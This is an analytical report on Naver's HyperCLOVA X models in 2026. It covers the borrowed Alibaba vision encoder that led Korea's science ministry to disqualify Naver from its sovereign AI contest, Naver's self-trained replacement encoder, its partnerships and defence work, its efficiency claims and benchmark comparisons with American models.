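### The encoder from Alibaba

In the first days of January 2026, people in the industry pointed out that the vision encoder in 32B Think had almost the same weights as one of Alibaba's. The main evidence was a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent, according to press reports. Korean newspapers called the Alibaba model "Qwen 2.4", but Naver named Qwen2.5-VL in its paper.

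Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists together entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (|a| × |b|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 96 percent. Two lists this short can easily score high by coincidence, but an encoder has hundreds of millions of weights, and two encoders that start from different random values would normally score close to zero. A score of 99.51 percent leaves little doubt that Naver started from Alibaba's weights.

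Such statistics can mislead when people apply them carelessly. Upstage had just faced a similar accusation of copying a Chinese model, but the accuser apologised after a public check found errors in the statistical reasoning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Naver confirmed that it had used the encoder, so its case did not depend on the statistics.

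Naver defended its use of Alibaba's encoder as an engineering decision. It told The Asia Business Daily (*Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*) that a proven, widely used encoder made the system more stable and more compatible with other developers' tools. The company compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which carries signals to the brain, and compared the language model, which it had trained in-house, to the brain. It added that it had its own vision technology, VUClip, and could replace the encoder later.

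The comparison to an optic nerve understates what the encoder does. An optic nerve mostly passes signals on, while a vision encoder is trained to pick out the features of a picture that matter, and the language model cannot recover what the encoder leaves out. Replacing the encoder would also take work, because the language model was trained on this encoder's output. For the Omni model, Naver's team first trained an adapter to connect the vision encoder, then trained the whole system on another 1.5 trillion tokens. A new encoder would probably require repeating part of that training.

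Critics had a weaker argument about the encoder's size, because it made up only about 2 percent of 32B Think's parameters. Alibaba's published design has 32 layers with a width of 1,280, which works out at somewhat under 0.7 billion parameters. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the share was about 12 percent, and the newspaper repeated that figure on the day of the ruling. That would be nearly 4 billion parameters, almost half the size of the 8B Omni model, which uses the same type of encoder. Naver was right that the borrowed share was small, although every image still had to pass through the encoder.

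### The ruling of 15 January 2026

The ministry scored the first round out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinion of ten outside experts and 25 for tests by 49 specialist users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. LG scored 33.6 on benchmarks (average about 30.4), 31.6 with the experts (about 28.5) and a perfect 25 with the users (about 20.8), which put it about 3 to 4 points above average in each part.

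Ryu kept the other teams' totals secret to avoid harming the companies. NC AI finished last, according to Kan and colleagues, so on points alone Naver would have advanced with the other three. Naver passed the benchmark stage, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of independence.

Ryu gave two accounts of what Naver had done wrong. In one, a team that used an open model should have made "concrete, demonstrable efforts to completely reset the weights" and retrained them on its own data. In the other, using an outside encoder was common practice, but Naver was at fault for using the weights "as-is", "in a frozen state", according to the ministry's answers in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Ryu said Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used both the video and audio encoders this way.

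Naver's published papers support him on audio but contradict him on vision. The Omni team wrote that the audio encoder stayed frozen throughout. Both teams wrote that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks, cultural objects and densely printed Korean text. The Omni paper also describes a short first stage with the vision encoder frozen, which is not quite consistent with that statement, but the team trained every parameter in the next stage.

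The similarity figure fits the papers better than it fits Ryu's account. A frozen copy would match the original at 100 percent. At 99.51 percent, the difference between the two sets of weights is about a tenth the size of the weights, as one would expect if Naver had continued to train Alibaba's encoder. This assumes the comparison used the same release of the encoder that Naver started from.

The ministry may have relied on a different report, because the experts judged documents and training logs that the teams had submitted. Naver's own statements may also have caused confusion. On 6 January a representative told The Asia Business Daily that encoders are among the areas that "do not require retraining", and also that Naver had given the model additional training in Korean culture. Naver later told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but Ryu said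 this explanation arrived too late to count.

Naver would still have failed the stricter version of the rule if the mistake had been corrected, because further training changes Alibaba's weights without resetting them, and the audio encoder was frozen anyway. Under the looser version, Naver would have had a good case for the vision encoder in 32B Think.

### What should count as independent

Naver had some reason to think the standard came late. On 7 January, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that "from scratch" had no specific criteria and no global standard. Eight days later, the ministry called training from newly initialised weights a minimum requirement. Kan and colleagues wrote that contestants had already submitted their models when the government decided what they could borrow.

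According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu said Naver had never asked whether it could use the encoders. Naver should have recognized from the phrase "from design to pre-training" that borrowed weights were a risk. Choi Byungho, who directs Korea University's AI research institute, thought the model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading of the call. He did not doubt Naver's technical ability but blamed its strategy.

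Lee Seong-yeop, a professor of technology management at Korea University, told DigitalToday that the project "must not carry the risk of technological dependence". He found the ruling predictable because the government wanted models for core national infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor of big data at Kyung Hee University, thought the ministry should reconsider its focus on building from scratch. "What matters is the rights relationship," he said. In his view, if Koreans have the right to modify a model and run it independently, it should not matter who trained each part.

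Lee Kyung-jeon's position is close to Naver's own 2023 definition of sovereign AI, and it deals well with the fear of losing a licence. The ministry accepted that the encoders carried no licensing restrictions. If Alibaba changed its terms, the change would normally apply to later releases, so Naver could keep using its copy.

The ministry's stronger argument concerned the purpose of the funding. Ryu said that teams should train models themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". If Korea pays companies so that its engineers learn to build every part of a modern model, a borrowed encoder leaves a gap in that knowledge even when the rights to it are secure. This justifies marking Naver down for the encoder, but it less clearly justifies disqualifying a team that had pre-trained its own language model. Ryu himself promised that scores in the next round would vary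 with the degree of in-house training.

The ministry said it had checked the other teams' reports and found that they met the requirement. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited earlier work, but treated this as an ethical issue, not a reason to fail them.

### The contest without Naver

The ministry had dropped two teams instead of one, so it opened a place to new applicants and to teams it had eliminated, without penalizing them for the first round. Naver could have reapplied with its own encoder, but it said it respected the government's judgment and was "not reviewing" a second attempt, according to DigitalToday. NC AI and Kakao also declined, and the ministry chose Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees.

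For the second round, the ministry added a panel of 185 ordinary citizens and had the experts check each model against a minimum standard of independence. It also raised the marks for the items on independence and practical use from 10 to 15 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). On 18 August 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced again, and Motif was eliminated.

Motif had the best benchmark result of the four teams. It scored 65.8 points overall, with 24.6 for benchmarks, 27.1 from the experts and 14.1 from users, according to Han (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*. The four-team averages were 22.5, 28.8 and 17.6, so Motif lost mainly because of the user tests. Users knew which company had made each model, and Kan and colleagues suspected that this helped well-known companies. The ministry said it showed the names because users could identify a model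 from its answers anyway.

The benchmarks also showed that the whole project was short of its target. Motif's model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63. The government calculated that the 95 percent target required more than 57, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. In January Ryu had said that some teams had reached 100 percent or more, but he was comparing each team with target models it had picked itself.

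The government concluded that it had spread its money too thinly. In October it announced a separate frontier AI project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment that private investors must match. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Ryu aimed to come close to the best Chinese models, and considered it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies.

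Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving this work to the two winners of the existing contest. Each team in that contest gets about 1,000 chips, and he feared that raising this to 10,000 or more would look like favouring particular companies, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reported. The ministry therefore decided to open a new call for applicants. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, still worried that one heavily funded company would gain a monopoly.

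The new project is open to companies outside the existing contest, so Naver could apply without rejoining the one it lost. The ministry hopes to choose whom to fund as early as February 2027, when it also plans to pick the contest's final two teams, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*. On 26 November the head of the agency that helps run the evaluations said it was still working on criteria that all the teams could accept.

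## Naver's change of course and its standing against US models in 2026

In January 2026, the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using Alibaba's vision encoder. In June, the company presented a vision encoder it had trained itself. The encoder is part of HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters that takes in text, images, video and sound. That year Naver also began developing language models with Nvidia and building specialised models for government and industry.

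### An encoder trained from random weights

NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes how the company trained the encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP. The encoder has 637 million parameters, about as many as the Alibaba encoder it replaced. The company started training from random values, "without importing any external weights at all".

In the first stage, the encoder learned to match pictures with captions. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training makes a picture's list more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of other captions. The team used about 30 billion Korean and English examples, counting repeats.

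Matching a whole picture to a caption teaches an encoder little about small print or background details. In the second stage, the team therefore connected the encoder to a small language model and trained the two together, then discarded the language model and kept the improved encoder. They started with low-resolution images and raised the resolution gradually to save computing power.

Naver also trained its own audio encoder on roughly 1,000 hours of speech from two public collections, LibriSpeech and Zeroth Korean. Most of that speech was English, because LibriSpeech consists of English audiobooks and Zeroth contains only about 50 hours of Korean, which is little for a model that Naver promotes for its Korean.

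By this account, the vision encoder meets the condition that Alibaba's encoder failed in January. But SEED 4B produces only text, unlike the earlier 8B Omni. The new encoders replace the borrowed parts for image and sound input, but not the borrowed vision tokenizer that 8B Omni needs to generate images.

SEED 4B has half the parameters of 8B Omni but beat it on every test NAVER Cloud published. Its biggest gain was 51.7 points on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. NAVER Cloud credits that gain to training in step-by-step reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the encoder. Gains of 3.7 and 11.3 points on two tests of reading documents and infographics are better evidence, although the language model and the rest of the training had also changed.

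Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B is a better comparison for SEED 4B because the two models are the same size. SEED 4B scored higher on WeMath (66.6 to 62.8) but lower on document reading (92.9 to 95.0) and on following speech in videos (42.2 to 46.1). These scores support Naver's January claim that it could replace the borrowed encoder, at least in a small model.

### Working with Nvidia

Naver Cloud became the first Korean company to join the Nemotron Coalition, according to 이 (2026) in *네이버클라우드, 국내 기업 최초 엔비디아 AI 개발 연합체 참여*. Nvidia set up the coalition to develop open models with other companies, including Mistral of France and Sarvam of India. Nvidia and Mistral build the base model, and the other members contribute data, tests and expertise.

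In its June announcement, NAVER Cloud (2026) said that frontier models were "becoming harder for any single company to build alone". A year earlier its chief executive, Kim Yu-won, had said that Korea was almost the only country besides the United States and China that could build them. Naver now planned to use what it learned from Nvidia to improve HyperCLOVA X in Korean, coding, mathematics and reasoning.

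The partnership worried some people in the Korean industry. One of them, speaking anonymously, said that Naver was ultimately Nvidia's customer and that its ability to build its own models could weaken (김, 2026, *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화*). The source also asked who would own the resulting weights if Naver used Nvidia's models in training. Naver also plans to use Nvidia's Cosmos to build a world model, which simulates how physical surroundings change, for cities and robots.

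NAVER Cloud replied to such doubts in the June announcement, writing that it trains HyperCLOVA X "from scratch on its own data", owns the model, and contributes only source code to the open ecosystem. In November, Nvidia vice-president Jonathan Cohen described a broader exchange. He said in Seoul that Naver was using Nemotron's datasets as well as its software, and combining them with Korean and company data. Naver also shares training data, tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning through the coalition, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"*.

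Naver therefore no longer trains the model only on its own data. The claim that it trains the model from scratch can still be true, because learning from another company's text does not copy that company's weights, and the ministry's January ruling concerned weights. It is also easier to settle who owns the weights as long as Naver starts from random values. The worry about lost skills is harder to dismiss, since choosing and cleaning data is a large part of building a model.

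### Models for defence, industry and cybersecurity

Naver Cloud first showed SEED 4B at a Korean military science conference, according to *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개* (강, 2026). The model is small enough to run on equipment with little computing power and no internet connection.

In September the company presented a wider defence plan. It would build a half-finished model from public and unclassified data, and its engineers would complete the model with classified data inside the military's closed network. The armed forces would keep control of the data and the finished model. According to *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (최, 2026), Yoo Kyung-beom, who runs the defence business, admitted that Naver Cloud was new to the field but called sovereign AI a condition of survival there.

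The case for a home-built model is stronger in defence than in most of Naver's other markets. A foreign open-weight model can also run on a closed network, but its users often cannot find out exactly what data it was trained on. NAVER Cloud points out that an army may have to check whether a particular version complies with its rules of engagement, which requires the exact training data. A developer that has kept full records can supply that data.

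Naver's work in manufacturing is at an earlier stage. In March it agreed with the Korean company Konan Technology to develop language models for defence and manufacturing, according to *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026). In November it signed an agreement with the nuclear operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, an existing customer, and KEPCO KDN, the power industry's IT company. *네이버클라우드·한수원, 원전 AX 협력* (이, 2026) reported that their staff are to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for their own work. Both are cooperation agreements, not announced sales.

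Naver is again part of a large government AI project, this one in cybersecurity. On 3 September the science ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to build a Korean security model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The government will lend up to 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ten months.

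Naver already had 4,000 of these chips and had started training before the project formally began. It had said that the chips could cut a training run from about 18 months to 1.5 months. The state's chips add only about 6 percent to Naver's 4,000, so data and access to customers are probably worth more to Naver than the extra chips. The consortium has about 830 terabytes of operating data from power, finance and telecoms organisations and will test its work in seven fields, according to 김's *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (2026).

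The consortium is aiming for a model of about 700 billion parameters. It will train HyperCLOVA X for defence against attacks and LG's EXAONE for carrying them out, so that it understands both sides. Naver is therefore relying for half of the work on a Korean rival, LG AI Research, which came first in the contest that Naver lost. In July, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, an open model of 750 billion parameters, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 AI 모델 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*.

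The consortium plans to publish its work for anyone to use, including commercially. The American company Anthropic restricts its Mythos models, which are strong in cybersecurity, to vetted organisations because of the risk of misuse. An open release would help small Korean security firms, but criminals could also download the model trained for attack if it were included.

### Performance per token

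In 2021 Naver advertised a model with more parameters than GPT-3. By 2026 it was emphasising how much work a customer gets for the money spent on tokens. An agent may run for hours and use far more tokens than a chatbot, so small differences in cost add up.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost as much per successful task. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 3 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Each success then costs $5 on average. A second model at half the price per token that uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time also costs $5 per success.

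Naver's work on efficiency goes back at least to *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model. In each layer of a language model, an attention step compares every token with other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. If the text doubles in length, the attention work roughly quadruples, while the feed-forward work only doubles. A network with fewer but wider layers therefore needs less computation on long texts.

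The researchers tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. They cut the layers from 26 to 18 and widened the feed-forward step from 7,168 units to 11,264, which kept the parameter count about the same. For a text of about 8,000 tokens, the theoretical computation fell by 13.7 percent. In the same training time, the wider model processed 15 percent more tokens and predicted unseen text as well as the deeper one.

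If the wider model needed the additional tokens to match the deeper one, the new shape did not produce a better model for the same training time. The benefit would then come mainly when customers use the model, because fewer layers also shorten the wait for each token. The researchers measured the effect at 3 billion parameters, and it could be larger or smaller in a model a hundred times that size.

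*HyperCLOVA X THINK* also reports that the full model needed far fewer hours of chip time than others of similar size. Most of that saving probably came from using less text. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Naver trained THINK on about 7 trillion tokens in its two main stages, while Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and Meta used 15 trillion for LLaMA 3. At equal size, THINK would need 39 percent of Qwen2.5's compute and 47 percent of LLaMA 3's. THINK still scored 69.7 percent on KMMLU, a Korean-language benchmark, against 63.5 percent for Alibaba's newer Qwen3 32B. But Naver has not disclosed THINK's number of parameters, so outsiders cannot confirm that the models were of similar size. The chip hours also appear to be calculated from an assumed speed, not measured.

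A month later, NAVER Cloud's *A new seed grows in the AI ecosystem* (2025) made a much bigger claim, putting the training cost of SEED Think, an open model with 14 billion parameters, at 1 percent of that of global competitors. The THINK researchers had planned to make an open version by cutting parts out of THINK and training the smaller model to imitate the original. If the 1 percent covers only that work, it leaves out the cost of the larger model.

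Naver planned to release a HyperCLOVA X model with 500 billion parameters in the second half of 2026. It intended the model to compete with Chinese models, according to *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026). On the day of that report in June, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, had the highest weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Six of the ten most used models were Chinese, three were Anthropic's and none was Korean.

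A model with 500 billion parameters can run efficiently if it uses only some of them for each token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has 550 billion parameters but uses about 55 billion at a time. On 30 October a Naver official said only that the company was continuing to improve HyperCLOVA X and increase its parameter count. Naver had apparently not released the new model by early December, so its efficiency is still only planned.

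Results from other Korean models support Naver's view that size is a poor guide to performance. Kim (2026) reported in Edaily that in August Upstage's model with 250 billion parameters scored 37 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, three times as large, scored 31. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's average cost and token use per task, which would be a fair test of Naver's claim once its model is available.

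### The distance to American models

The newest HyperCLOVA X model with a published independent score is 32B Think, from December 2025. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes which benchmarks its Intelligence Index combines, so only scores on the same version can be compared. The table shows scores from two versions. The December scores come from The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. For version 4.0, Naver's score comes from Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* and the American scores come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

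| Model | December 2025 version | Version 4.0, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | 44 | 23.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 49 |

Naver's model scored 60 percent as high as GPT-5.2 on the older version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark and 46 percent as high on the newer one. Its relative score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced some tests that many models could pass with harder ones closer to business work, not because the model had become worse. Dataconomy does not say which version its 23.7 figure comes from, but its data date from March 2026, when version 4.0 was in use.

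The model scored 87 percent on a simulated customer service test, but 12 percent on difficult tasks in a computer terminal and 12 percent on questions about long documents. Naver wants its next model to work as an agent for hours without supervision, which requires the skills in which this one was weakest.

A model with 32 billion parameters is at a disadvantage in a comparison with much larger American models. Naver may also run stronger models in its own services that outsiders have not tested. But the American companies have released newer models too. By June, on version 4.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The leading models in the firm's ranking now include Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a Naver score on the same version, the gap to these models cannot be measured, but it is probably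 wider than in early 2026.

Naver has also lost ground in Korea. In December 2025 its model scored one point below the best Korean model, from Motif Technologies. Motif's August score of 47 was three points above the best open Chinese models in the June ranking, although the two rankings used slightly different versions of the index. Motif came much closer to the leading American models than Naver's last tested model did.

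### Users and revenue

Naver's advantage is that many Koreans already search, shop and pay on its sites. In June 2026 it fully launched AI Tab, a conversational search service that had passed 10 million users by July. AI Tab uses a model that Naver developed from HyperCLOVA X, changing its size and structure to make answers faster.

The 10 million people who have used AI Tab equal about a fifth of South Korea's population, but many may have tried it only once, since it can be opened from ordinary Naver search results. The figure is therefore not comparable with monthly user numbers for ChatGPT or Gemini, which count people who return.

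When Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, presented the third-quarter results on 12 November, she said the company planned to release a personal agent app by the end of the year. The app would search, book and shop for its users, who would confirm payments themselves. Choi expected people to choose an agent for its trustworthiness and security, and thought Naver's long experience of running search and payments together would set it apart (박, 2026, *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수*), an argument that does not require Naver to have the best model.

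Choi said the app would combine Naver's models with outside models according to the task, while a Naver model handled the conversation with the user. This is a sensible approach when other companies' models are stronger, but Naver would depend on outside suppliers for part of the service unless it ran open-weight models on its own computers.

Naver's accounts give little indication of how much HyperCLOVA X earns. Third-quarter revenue rose 10.7 percent from a year earlier to 3.47 trillion won ($2.6 billion), while operating profit fell 20.9 percent to 451 billion won because of spending on AI. Naver's operating margin dropped from about 18 percent to 13 percent. The company divides its revenue into its main platform, financial services and global business, with no separate line for AI. It credits AI with helping advertising sales, but when better targeting leads advertisers to spend more,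 the accounts do not record the increase as language model revenue.

Naver's clearest AI income will come from providing computing power through the AI factory, not from HyperCLOVA X. The factory is due to open in the first half of 2027 with 55 megawatts of capacity.
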